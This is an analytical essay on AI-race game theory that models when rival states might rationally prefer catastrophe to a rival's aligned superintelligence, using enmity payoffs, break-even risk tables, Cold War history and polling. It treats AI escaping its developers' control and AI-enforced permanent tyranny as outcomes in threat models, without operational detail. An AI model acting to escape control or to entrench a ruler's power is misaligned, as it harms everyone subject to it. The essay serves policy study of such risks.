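# When would rational actors prefer racing to catastrophe over a rival's aligned AI?

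## The choice and the preference behind it

An AI race is a contest in which states or companies accept extra danger to build very powerful AI before their rivals. The danger that most worries researchers is that a hurried developer loses control of its AI and everyone dies. Studies of such races usually assume that the racers consider this outcome at least as bad as losing, but some actors may prefer it to losing. A government could believe that its people would suffer things worse than death under a hostile power with an obedient superintelligent AI. If it holds that belief consistently, this changes how much risk it should take and which treaties it should sign.

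### Four options and three outcomes

In a hypothetical race, two hostile states, Arden and Borea, are each perhaps a year away from superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. Neither is sure who is ahead. Most writers on the subject have the United States and China in mind, though Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

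Arden can race, developing faster by accepting a higher chance of disaster. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that a country can always speed up by moving resources away from reducing risk. Arden can also yield, stopping while Borea carries on. It can seek a mutual halt, an agreement under which both sides stop or slow down. Or it can attack Borea's project before Borea finishes it. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think a state might try this with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war small.

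The race can end in three ways. Arden gets an AI that does what Arden wants, Borea gets one that does what Borea wants, or somebody's AI escapes control and everyone dies. From here on, "catastrophe" means that last outcome. A mutual halt postpones all three for as long as it holds, so it has its own value, h. Real races could also end in nuclear war or with two AI powers that neither dominate nor destroy each other, but most of the formal models use the three endings above or something close to them.

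### Aligned to whom

AI researchers call a system "aligned" when it reliably does what its developers or users intend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define the word in roughly this way in *Against racing to AGI*. This definition doesn't require the intentions to be good, so an AI that ran a secret police force exactly as its owners wished would count as aligned. Rendall and colleagues expect states and their leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests, which need not be humanity's.

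If Borea solves the alignment problem, Arden has less reason to fear extinction, because Borea's AI will probably not kill everyone. But Arden then faces a hostile state with a superintelligent AI that obeys it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list misuse of aligned AI as a catastrophic risk, alongside takeover by misaligned AI.

How much Arden has to fear depends on what the servant can do. The strongest fears assume a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on every other state and keep doing so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first guarantees such an advantage. A state slightly behind might still be able to defend itself, and it could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. They add that losing the race would be much less frightening if the winner could not dominate anyone. Katzke and Futerman think a decisive military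 advantage would require a very rapid jump in capability and a way to defeat the other side's nuclear deterrent.

The word "own" raises a similar problem. An AI aligned to Arden would in practice obey a company, a ministry or a president, and Katzke and Futerman warn that whoever controlled it would hold the same kind of advantage over their fellow citizens. Arden's president and a dissident in its prisons could rank Borea's AI quite differently, but the choice depends on the preferences of the people who decide whether to race.

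### Rational choice and the enmity scale

"Rational" has a narrow sense in this debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes a minimal account of rationality, which concerns whether a person's beliefs, desires and choices fit together, not which desires are appropriate. A government that would rather see humanity die out than live under Borea can be rational in this sense even if it is wicked or badly mistaken about Borea.

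Expected utility theory is the standard theory of how to choose under uncertainty. To apply it, Arden gives each possible result of an act a number for how much it values that result, multiplies each number by the probability of the result, and adds up the products. Then it picks the act with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* separates two uses of the theory, as advice about how people should decide and as a description of how they do. Whether a rational actor would race to catastrophe is a question about how it should decide, and real cabinets may do something else. A companion entry under the same title (2022) lists standing challenges to the theory, and two matter here. Some people may regard an outcome as infinitely bad, and some may find two outcomes impossible to compare. A leader who thinks either of these things about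 Borea's victory has no finite place on the scale that follows.

That scale comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early formal model of an AI race in which teams cut safety further as their enmity grows. In the model, a team's own successful AI is worth 1, an AI disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity.

With e = 0, Arden does not care who builds the AI as long as it is aligned. With e = 0.5, Arden values Borea's aligned AI the same as a coin toss between its own aligned AI and the death of everyone. With e = 1, Arden is indifferent between Borea's aligned AI and catastrophe. With e = 1.5, Borea's aligned AI has a value of −0.5, so Arden would prefer human extinction. Arden would then consider certain extinction no worse than a gamble with a two-thirds chance of Borea's aligned AI and a one-third chance of its own.

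These numbers measure how much worse each outcome is than Arden's own success. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the scale to competing firms, where e = 0.4 means that another firm's win is 40% as bad as disaster. It suggests that firms might have low enmity because a disaster would threaten the wider economy they care about.

An example from Katzke and Futerman shows how much the choice depends on e. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China builds one instead. Katzke and Futerman count Chinese dominance and loss of control as equally bad, which amounts to e = 1, so the United States builds. If we also assume, for simplicity, that China's AI would be aligned to China and that a world where nobody builds is as good for the United States as one where it wins,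 then building is worth 0.9 and holding back is worth 1 − 0.2e. At e = 1, holding back is worth 0.8, so building is better. At e = 0.5, the two options tie. At e = 1.5, holding back is worth only 0.7, and the United States should build even if the risk of losing control were 25%.

### The case that the models leave out

Armstrong and colleagues noted that enmity above 1 would describe teams who hate each other so much that they prefer a disaster to the other winning, but they set the case aside as "beyond the scope of the current paper."

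Most later work also keeps enmity at or below 1, though its payoffs have to be rescaled to show this. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the winner a payoff of 1, the loser of a safe race 1 − W, and both sides −C if control fails. W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 to 1, and C is the harm from uncontrolled AI. Rescaling these payoffs so that catastrophe is 0 and winning is 1 gives an enmity of W/(1 + C), which never exceeds 1 and shrinks as catastrophe gets worse. Even if the winner takes everything (W = 1), enmity is only 0.5 when catastrophe is as bad as winning is good (C = 1).

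*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, implies much less hostility still. In its basic model, losing is exactly as bad as winning is good, and in one of its examples, doom is nine times as bad as losing. Converted in the same way, these values give an enmity of 0.2.

Analysts who do set defeat equal to catastrophe tend to be uneasy about it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on using computer chips to enforce AI agreements, gives both outcomes the value 0 for simplicity but calls this probably unrealistic, since states would likely prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AIs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark in a footnote that extinction may be substantially worse than an adversary's dominance. Both remarks are asides. They are plausible for most states, but they don't establish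 what a particular frightened or vengeful leader would prefer.

### When the other side is choosing too

Arden's best choice depends on what Borea does, and Borea's depends on what Arden does. Game theory analyses such situations using the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would each rather have company than their favourite coffee. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, and the definition provides no way to choose the better one.

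In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had held back. To set out the case for racing, which they go on to reject, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give each side 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Arden therefore does better by racing whether Borea holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0). The same holds for Borea, so both race and each gets 2.

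In a coordination game, which many writers call a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, but both sides prefer restraint. In Katzke and Futerman's version, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone is worth 2, racing together 1 and holding back alone 0. Arden wants to hold back if Borea holds back and race if Borea races, so it needs assurance that Borea will hold back.

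In the LessWrong post's model, how bad a state thinks it would be to lose to its enemy has no effect on whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. A state can't lose to a rival that has paused, so when it considers breaking a mutual pause, it compares the pause only with winning and with catastrophe. But the more Arden fears losing, the more confident it must be that Borea will pause before it will do the same.

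This result depends on whether one state still builds the AI after the pause. In the post, a mutual pause means that nobody builds it. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the two states pause to make development as safe as possible, and one of them still wins in the end. If Arden and Borea are evenly matched, this kind of pause gives Arden an even chance of its own AI and an even chance of Borea's, so h = 1 − e/2. The pause is attractive at e = 0.5, where h = 0.75, but h falls to 0.25 at e = 1.5. If e exceeds 2, which is beyond the range the published model considers, Arden would prefer extinction to a perfectly safe pause followed by a fair contest.

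### Three claims that people run together

Arguments for racing often conflate three claims about the rival's AI: that it would be bad, that it would be worse than death, and that preventing it is worth risking death. The physicist Arthur Compton, whom Katzke and Futerman quote, separated these claims during the Second World War. When it seemed possible that the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere, he said it was better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Compton plainly thought a Nazi victory would be terrible, but he did not think it worse than everyone's death, and he was unwilling to risk human extinction to prevent it.

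The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", by contrast, literally ranks death above defeat, which is enmity greater than 1, but people read it loosely. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who take it to have meant that losing seemed worse than *risking* nuclear war. They fear that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. Those officials would not have to think defeat worse than death. Suppose that yielding would certainly give Borea a working, aligned AI, and that racing would certainly make Arden first, with some risk of catastrophe. An Arden with e = 0.3 would much rather be conquered than go extinct, but it should still race at any risk below 30%.

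Even an actor that considers defeat worse than catastrophe should not always race. Let e be 1.5, which means Arden considers Borea's victory worse than catastrophe. Suppose that Borea has only a 5% chance of ever building its AI, and that otherwise life goes on as well as it would under Arden's AI. Yielding is then worth 0.925 to Arden, while a race with a 20% risk of catastrophe is worth at most 0.8, so Arden should yield.

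An enmity above 1 does not by itself determine what an actor chooses, and much of the danger in races arises at lower values. The remaining questions are how a sane person could come to rank a rival's victory below extinction, and what changes once they do. Such a person might tolerate any risk, or only somewhat more than other people. They might give up on safety entirely, or attack a rival who is pulling ahead. There may still be an agreement that two such enemies would sign and keep.

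## Why someone might judge a rival's victory worse than death

Someone in Arden could rank Borea's victory below extinction if they believed four things: Borea's obedient AI would give it control over everyone else, Borea would use that control cruelly, nobody could ever take that control away, and life under Borea would then be worse than no life at all or would destroy something Arden values more than survival. This is an argument from dread, the fear of what would happen to oneself and the people one cares about. Spite, the wish to hurt a rival for its own sake, can produce the same ranking without any of these beliefs.

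A person who rejects one of the steps can still fear defeat and work hard to avoid it, but will have trouble explaining why everyone's death would be better.

### Control that nobody can end

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about a decisive strategic advantage apply to the first step, and the political scientist James Fearon also doubts that AI can yield one. Even if Borea gets such an advantage, Arden needs some reason to think that the resulting tyranny would last, since past tyrannies ended.

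The economist Bryan Caplan wrote in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that an eternity of totalitarianism would perhaps be worse than extinction. He argued that a totalitarian world government could outlast earlier totalitarian regimes. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. In the Soviet Union and China, the successors of Stalin and Mao cared less about the cause and loosened the system, and people could learn that life was better elsewhere. Under a world government, Caplan argued, there would be no foreign armies and no better-off countries to compare with. New technology might also solve the problem of succession, for instance by extending leaders' lives or helping them to select for obedience. He guessed that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government arising within a thousand years and then lasting at least a thousand more. He raised the estimate to 25% if the world came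 under a single government within a century.

These are one economist's guesses, and AI played little part in them. AI is central to *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A dictator's aims get lost because dictators die and their deputies have aims of their own. An AI need not age, and its owners could store exact copies of its goals, check the copies against one another for drift, and hand the police and the army to AIs with the same goals. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an institution built this way could pursue the same aims for millions of years, and plausibly for much longer.

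That argument shows at most that a regime could make its tyranny permanent. Arden must also assume that Borea's rulers would want to bind themselves and all their successors, and they might not. If the rulers later relented, an AI that faithfully obeys them would still obey, so the tyranny could end in a way that it couldn't under an AI with fixed goals of its own.

### What the winner would do with it

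Past tyrants needed their subjects to grow food, pay taxes and fight. A ruler with enough capable AI would need nobody, and so would have one less selfish reason to keep people healthy or even alive. Borea might also want revenge for the race.

The worst futures described in the literature are much worse than ordinary dictatorship. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, discuss outcomes with far more suffering than Earth has ever contained. If minds that run on computers can suffer, much of that suffering could be theirs, because their owners could copy them in vast numbers. A regime that believed its enemies deserved endless punishment could cause suffering on that scale deliberately, and an indifferent regime could cause it while pursuing other goals.

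In the real debate, the rival in Borea's position is usually China under the Chinese Communist Party. The Party's record includes the famine of the Great Leap Forward, which killed tens of millions of people, and the repression of Uyghurs and Tibetans. AI could extend the Party's reach by reading every message, and it might enforce loyalty inside the Party better than human officials do.

Even so, average welfare in a future led by the Party might be fairly high. Governments repress their people partly because they fear losing power, and a Party with superintelligence would have little to fear from protests. If small drones could stop anyone who turned violent, the Party would have less reason to police opinions in advance. Central planning has failed partly because planners could not gather and use enough information, and a superintelligence should be able to avoid another disaster like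 the Great Leap Forward. In a world made rich by superintelligence, keeping everyone comfortable would cost the rulers almost nothing.

Such a future would more likely lose moral progress. Over the past few centuries, people have learned to take seriously the interests of peasants, women, minorities and (to some extent) animals, often against the wishes of those in charge. In a world with one official doctrine and a handful of leaders, people would have few ways to discover that the doctrine is wrong. If better values would eventually have produced a far better civilisation, the loss could be enormous, but it wouldn't make the remaining future bad. On the enmity scale, it might lower the value of the rival's victory to 0.3 or 0.1 (an e of 0.7 or 0.9), which is still better than extinction.

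One weakness in the hopeful case is that authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed just because they felt secure. China loosened after Mao because its leaders changed, and lock-in might prevent such a change. The most likely result seems to be a dull and unfree future with decent living standards, with some probability of something much worse. Informed people differ widely on how high that probability is.

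### The same fear in Beijing

A Chinese leader can go through the four steps with the United States as Borea. President Trump has said that his country is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" (quoted in Pew Research Center, 2026). His administration also wants "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" (RAND, *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*). An official in Beijing can read these statements as a plan for China's permanent subordination without being paranoid. Chinese schools teach the "century of humiliation" that began with the Opium Wars, and the Party has studied the Soviet collapse closely.

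An American victory might bring automated sanctions against anyone who opposes American policy, or a forced change of government. Party leaders could expect prison or exile, while a shopkeeper in Chengdu might notice little change or gain some freedoms.

An American victory might not be a victory for American democracy, if Katzke and Futerman are right about how much power the AI's controllers would have at home. People who reach high office tend to want power more than most, so each side could be right about what the other would do with an obedient superintelligence.

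### Worse than being killed

Fear of genocide alone can't make a leader judge a rival's victory worse than extinction. Suppose Arden's leader is certain that Borea would kill every citizen of Arden, and cares only about those citizens. They die under either outcome, so the leader is indifferent between Borea's victory and extinction, and the leader's enmity, e, is exactly 1. If the leader cares even slightly about the rest of humanity, Borea's victory is better than extinction because other people survive it. For e to exceed 1, the leader must expect Borea's victory to bring something worse than being killed.

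People rate some medical conditions as worse than death, so health economists have had to put numbers on such judgments. Their usual scale gives full health a value of 1 and being dead a value of 0. In a method called the time trade-off, an interviewer asks how many years of full health would be as good as ten years in some worse condition. Someone who answers six gives the condition a value of 0.6.

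This question doesn't work for a condition so bad that the person would rather die at once. One solution is to add ten healthy years before the condition. The person compares ten healthy years followed by ten years in the condition with a shorter life of *x* healthy years. If the two lives seem equally good, the condition's value is (*x* − 10)/10. Someone who finds them equally good when *x* is 4 would give up six healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones, so the condition's value is −0.6. If Arden's leader valued life under Borea at −0.6, e would be 1.6.

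Paul Dolan's *Modeling Valuations for EuroQol Health States* (1997) used an earlier version of the method and drew on interviews with about 3,000 people in Britain. The worst condition on the questionnaire scored −0.594. It combined confinement to bed, an inability to wash or dress, extreme pain and extreme anxiety or depression. A later English study by Nancy Devlin and colleagues (2018), with a revised questionnaire and different methods, put its worst condition at −0.285. Ordinary people can therefore judge some lives worse than death and say roughly how much worse, though the figure varies considerably with the method.

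Those people were imagining extreme pain, and most tyranny is not like that. Americans pictured communism as something milder. *Seeing Red*, White's paper on American opinion in the Cold War, describes a 1983 survey in which 92% believed that people in a communist country heard only the news their government wanted them to hear, and 75% believed that they always had to be afraid of the police. Hundreds of millions of people lived in such countries, and nearly all of them chose to go on living. Patients also tend to rate their own condition higher than healthy people do when they try to imagine it. Free people who imagine life under a dictator may similarly underrate it.

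A defender of the fourth step can reply that people under past tyrannies could flee, hide or, as a last resort, die. A state with AI guards in every room might prevent all three and keep its victims alive to punish them. The choices people made under Stalin would then be weak evidence of what people would prefer under such a state. But this argument rests on a much narrower fear than loss of freedom, and Arden would need evidence that Borea's rulers want to torment people and not only to rule them.

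Some people might prefer extinction because they value liberty, honour or faith more than survival. This reasoning works only if they think an ideal can suffer a wrong worse than its disappearance. If Arden only wants as much liberty as possible, Borea's victory is no worse than extinction, which would leave nobody to be free, and may be better, since freedom could return one day. But a believer might hold that forced apostasy endangers souls while death does not, and a patriot might think it more shameful for the nation to serve its enemy than to perish. Expected utility theory can accommodate either view, but evidence about living conditions under Borea will do little to change either one.

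### How sure one would have to be

Nobody in Arden knows what Borea would do. Suppose that Borea's victory leads to domination, with a value of −1, with probability *d*, and otherwise to a tolerable world worth 0.8. Its expected value is

−1 × *d* + 0.8 × (1 − *d*) = 0.8 − 1.8*d*.

This is negative only if *d* is greater than 0.8/1.8, or about 44%. If Arden thinks domination has a 20% chance, Borea's victory is worth 0.44 to it, and *e* is 0.56, well below 1.

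The 44% applies to all the steps of the argument together. If there are four steps (Borea gains control, uses it cruelly, keeps it forever and makes life worse than death), and each is equally likely given the earlier ones, then each needs a probability of about 82%. At 70% per step, which already sounds pessimistic, the probability of all four is only 24%.

The answer also depends on how bad domination would be. If domination has a value of −*b*, the break-even chance is 0.8/(0.8 + *b*).

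| Value of domination (extinction = 0) | Chance of domination above which extinction is better |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 80% |
| −1 | 44% |
| −3 | 21% |
| −9 | 8% |
| −99 | 0.8% |

To judge a rival's victory worse than death, Arden would have to be nearly certain that it would lead to a harsh but ordinary dictatorship, though a chance of less than 1% could be enough if the outcome were the vast suffering that Sotala and Gloor discuss. This makes the argument powerful but rather too easy to defend, because anyone who finds the probability too low can restore the conclusion by imagining a worse outcome.

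The same reasoning applies to Arden's own AI, which cruel people could also come to control. Suppose Arden's victory has a 0.5% chance of an outcome worth −99 and is otherwise worth 1. Its expected value is only 0.5. A leader who bases the decision on tiny chances of a hellish outcome has to count them for both Arden and Borea. The case for extinction then depends on the difference between the two, which is much harder to estimate than how bad the worst case would be.

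### Hook, Russell and Castro

In 1958 the philosophers Sidney Hook and Bertrand Russell argued about this choice in the American magazine *The New Leader*. Russell had said that if the Soviet Union refused every reasonable plan for disarmament, he would want the West to disarm alone, even if communism then came to dominate the world. He expected communist rule to be terrible, but he argued that bad governments soften or fall in time, while extinction is permanent.

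Hook thought that people who will do anything to stay alive will end up betraying every person and cause they care about. He also denied that the West had to choose between war and surrender. It could probably avoid both if it was visibly willing to fight, whereas announcing Russell's preference would invite Moscow to threaten it. The diplomat George Kennan had said that it was better to be Red than dead. *Civil Defense*, a later article on American policy, similarly replies that the United States had so far managed to be neither.

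Russell's argument rests on tyrannies ending, and he was right about Soviet communism, which mellowed after Stalin and collapsed in 1991. He would need a new argument if AI could make tyrannies permanent. Hook defended a *risk* of nuclear war, which is easier to justify than war itself. Someone who thinks that firmness will probably prevent both nuclear war and communist rule can agree with Hook's policy and also agree with Russell that communism is better than extinction.

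Fidel Castro came closer to judging a rival's victory worse than death. On 26 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, he wrote to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that he expected an American attack within days. He argued that if the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba, the Soviet Union must never let them strike first with nuclear weapons, and that the invasion would be the moment to remove that danger forever, however terrible the solution. Khrushchev took this as a call for a nuclear first strike. He replied that Cuba would have burned in the resulting war, and that communists did not fight imperialism in order to die. Castro answered that the Cubans had known they would be annihilated in such a war and had not asked Khrushchev to withdraw the missiles.

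Castro was evidently ready to lose his whole country, but his letter doesn't show that he preferred human extinction to an American victory. He believed that an American nuclear strike might follow an invasion anyway, so he saw his choice as partly one between two nuclear wars. Khrushchev did not follow the advice in the letter. When the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg asked Castro about that advice in 2010, Castro said it hadn't been worth it.

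### What people have told pollsters

During the Berlin crisis, a standoff between the Soviet Union and the West over the divided city, British pollsters asked the public, "Would you rather be Red than dead?" Time, which called the question "loaded", reported that 31% chose communist rule, 21% chose nuclear war, and 48% refused to answer.

Americans sounded far more warlike. White reports a 1960s Gallup poll in which 80% would fight an all-out nuclear war and only 6% would live under communist rule. *Better Dead Than Red*, a page from an online archive on civil defence, gives 82% for a 1961 poll but omits the wording of the question. This may well be the same poll or a closely related one.

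The wording probably explains part of the gap between the two countries. The British had to choose between "Red" and "dead", while the Americans, in White's paraphrase, had to choose between living under communism and *fighting* a war, which many of them thought they might survive. Several months after the missile crisis, Gallup asked Americans about their chances of surviving an all-out nuclear war. 5% called them very good, 37% put them at 50-50, and 52% called them poor. In Britain, according to Time, only 3% thought they had a good chance of surviving.

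An American who expected a 50% chance of survival, and who valued life after the war as highly as victory, would have given the war a value of 0.5 and chosen to fight at any e above 0.5. The 80% figure could therefore hold even if hardly anyone thought communism was worse than certain death, let alone worse than the death of everyone on Earth. The share of Americans who rated their chances of survival as poor rose from about 40% in the 1950s to about 70% by 1983, according to *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986).

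People were also more cautious when they considered a real decision. In September 1962, Gallup asked whether the United States should invade Cuba. Among those who thought an all-out war with Russia unlikely, 36% were in favour, compared with 19% of those who thought it likely (Smith 2003, *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion*). The comparison isn't exact, because Cuba mattered much less than communist rule at home would have. Still, the prospect of a world war put many people off, even when most Americans told pollsters they would rather fight one than live under communism.

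Polls about the AI race show milder views. In the poll closest to this question, America's New Majority Project found that a plurality of Americans thought Chinese leadership in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid AI development at home, but it did not ask which outcome they would prefer. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead as a result. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters chose mandatory safety standards over no regulation by 78% to 14%.

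Many Americans want their country to win the AI race, but their support is far from desperate. In June 2026, 43% told the Pew Research Center that it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54% to 34%). RAND found stronger support in a survey of 2,000 Americans, most of whom thought American leadership in AI was crucial.

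None of these questions makes people choose between defeat and extinction. A better poll would describe life under a victorious rival, state the chance that everyone dies, and vary that chance to see when people change their minds. The existing polls show that many people fear a Chinese lead and that most would give up some speed for safety. These results are hard to reconcile with a public that thinks defeat is worse than death, but they are weak evidence about the few officials who would make the decision.

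### Who may decide

Some people would rather die than live in certain futures. In December 1961, Berlo, Bettinghaus and colleagues interviewed 3,514 people by telephone in eight American cities that were not chosen to represent the country (*The Fallout Protection Booklet*, 1963). Of these people, 27% agreed that life after a nuclear attack would be such a savage struggle that it wouldn't be worth living through, and 66% disagreed. Three in ten would not have wanted to survive if most of their friends and neighbours were dead. Yet 89% thought that people have a duty to try to live as long as they can.

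A government that chose extinction on behalf of the 27% would also kill the 66%. The historian Josephus describes something like this at Masada, a fortress where Jewish rebels held out against Rome in the first century. When defeat was certain, the men agreed to kill their families and then one another so that nobody would become a slave. Two women and five children survived by hiding in a water channel. Historians doubt parts of the story, but it illustrates a real problem, because the men decided for everyone and at least two of the women disagreed.

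The social critic Lewis Mumford applied the same objection to whole countries. According to *The Shadow Of Death*, a history of American attitudes to nuclear war, in 1959 he compared those who thought any country had the right to make such a decision to Captain Ahab, who destroys his own ship to get at a whale. Governments claim a right to risk their citizens' lives in war, but it is hard to see how that right could cover the people of third countries, let alone the rival state's children. Nearly four out of five people live in neither the United States nor China, and most of them would probably get by whichever country won.

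The best answer to Mumford is that a government that yields also decides for others. If Borea's rule would be permanent and unbearable, a government that lets it happen condemns generations of people who never had a say. This answer has some force, but it needs all four steps to hold. If even one fails, most people under Borea would have lives they wanted to keep, and Arden would have ended those lives because of a forecast.

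## How much risk the preference justifies

Enmity determines how dangerous a race Arden should accept rather than yield. That limit rises steeply well before enmity reaches 1, so even a government that still considers extinction the worst outcome can have reason to run enormous risks.

### The break-even risk

Let r be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, whoever is ahead. If it doesn't, Arden wins with probability p, which is worth 1, and Borea wins with probability 1 − p, which is worth 1 − e. On average, surviving the race is worth p + (1 − p)(1 − e), which simplifies to 1 − e(1 − p). Catastrophe is worth 0, so racing is worth

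(1 − r)(1 − e(1 − p)).

If Arden yields, Borea carries on alone. Borea succeeds safely with probability q and otherwise causes a catastrophe, so yielding is worth

q(1 − e).

For e below 1, Arden should race only if r is less than

1 − q(1 − e)/(1 − e(1 − p)).

The model by Armstrong and colleagues has no option to yield, so it has no such limit. If Arden doesn't care who wins (e = 0), the limit is 1 − q, so Arden should race only if racing is safer than letting Borea develop the AI alone. If Borea is sure to succeed alone and Arden is sure to win a race, the limit is e.

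The table assumes that Borea, left alone, has an 80% chance of succeeding safely (q = 0.8).

| Enmity (e) | Limit if Arden has a 10% chance of winning | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 47% | 58% |
| 0.8 | 43% | 73% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 58% | 85% | 91% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At e = 0.9, Arden thinks Borea's aligned AI is only slightly better than extinction. Yielding gives Arden an 80% chance of an outcome worth 0.1, for an expected value of 0.08. An evenly matched race with an 85% risk of killing everyone is worth a little more, because Arden has an even chance of winning if everyone survives. To justify a 95% risk, e would have to be about 0.97.

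These limits are the highest risks Arden should accept, and it would always prefer a safer race. Political scientists use a similar quantity for nuclear crises. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike it will run to prevail. Resolve is higher when giving in would be worse for the state, and lower when the catastrophe would be worse. A state with high resolve may still dislike every step towards war. But a nuclear crisis ends when one side gives in, whereas Borea's project stays dangerous after Arden yields, so even an Arden with no enmity accepts a 20% risk in the table.

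### Above an enmity of 1

Once e exceeds 1, yielding has a negative value, so any race worth at least 0 is better. If e is 1.5 and the sides are evenly matched, racing is worth 0.25(1 − r) and yielding is worth −0.4, so Arden should race even at a 99% risk. Arden still has a reason to care about safety, because cutting the risk from 50% to 10% raises the value of racing from 0.125 to 0.225.

That reason disappears when e exceeds 1/(1 − p). Arden then prefers extinction even to a race with no risk of catastrophe, because Borea might win the race. With e = 3 and even odds of winning, a safe race is worth −0.5 to Arden, a race with a 50% risk of catastrophe is worth −0.25, and certain catastrophe is worth 0, so Arden would want its own safety work to fail.

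An actor with an even chance of winning would prefer certain extinction to the race if its enmity were above 2. This threshold rises to 10 for an actor with a 90% chance of winning and falls to about 1.1 for one with a 10% chance. If Arden and Borea both had an enmity of 1.2 and Arden were far behind, only Arden would prefer certain extinction to the race.

At lower enmity the laggard is more cautious than the front-runner, as the table shows, because it has less to gain from racing. Roussel and colleagues find that under some conditions the laggard races while the front-runner pauses. In their model a front-runner gains little by racing because it can pause and still win, whereas in the calculation here an actor that yields gives up any chance of winning.

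If Arden is behind and very hostile, it might even yield in the hope that Borea has an accident. With e = 3 and a 10% chance of winning, a perfectly safe race is worth −1.7 to Arden and yielding is worth −1.6. Arden would then race only if racing carried at least a 6% risk of catastrophe.

### Ordinary rivalry is enough

A race can become extremely dangerous even if every player would rather lose than suffer a catastrophe. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race that is already under way. The winner takes nearly everything, the loser gets about nothing, and a failed AI does enormous damage to both, so losing is much better than catastrophe. Tan still finds a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which rational players deploy their AI even though its expected value is negative. The risk of ruin is the same for the leader and the follower, so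 it doesn't affect a player's decision about whether to go first. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the region in this model, because players keep deploying while the expected harm grows.

The break-even calculation can reproduce this result. Suppose catastrophe is equally likely whether or not Arden joins the race, so that q = 1 − r. The expected payoffs of racing and yielding then share the factor (1 − r), which cancels, so Arden should race if it has any enmity and any chance of winning.

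Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, gets a similar result from a simple game about AI that designs better AI. Each player gains 1 from starting such a process, but a process started by either player causes expected damage to both. If two processes are no riskier than one and the damage to each player is 1.5, there is an equilibrium in which both start and each gets −0.5, although each would get 0 if neither started. A player who expects the other to start will suffer the damage anyway, and so may as well take the benefit.

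The result changes if each process adds its own risk. At a damage of 1.5 per process, starting one is then a mistake whatever the other player does. Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between. Tan's cancellation has the same weakness, since it requires that holding back doesn't reduce the risk. If two hurried projects are more dangerous than Borea working alone, as most people who worry about races believe, the risk doesn't cancel and the limits in the table apply, which are high enough to be alarming.

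### What the two-way choice leaves out

So far Arden has had to choose between racing and yielding. Hook (1962) thought that the balance of terror might last until both sides disarmed under inspection, and a mutual halt gives Arden a comparable way out. Suppose the halt holds (cheating is a separate problem) and is worth h = 0.5, midway between extinction and Arden's own aligned AI. Racing beats it only if r is less than 1 − h/(1 − e(1 − p)). For two equal contenders, again with q = 0.8, the limits are:

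| Enmity (e) | Highest risk at which racing beats yielding | Highest risk at which racing beats a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 73% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 85% | 9% |
| 1.5 | any risk | none |

Greater enmity lowers the value of racing as well as yielding, because Borea might win the race. At e = 1.5, even a perfectly safe race is worth only 0.25, half as much as the halt. A leader who would rather race at a 99% risk of catastrophe than yield should therefore be eager to sign a halt agreement.

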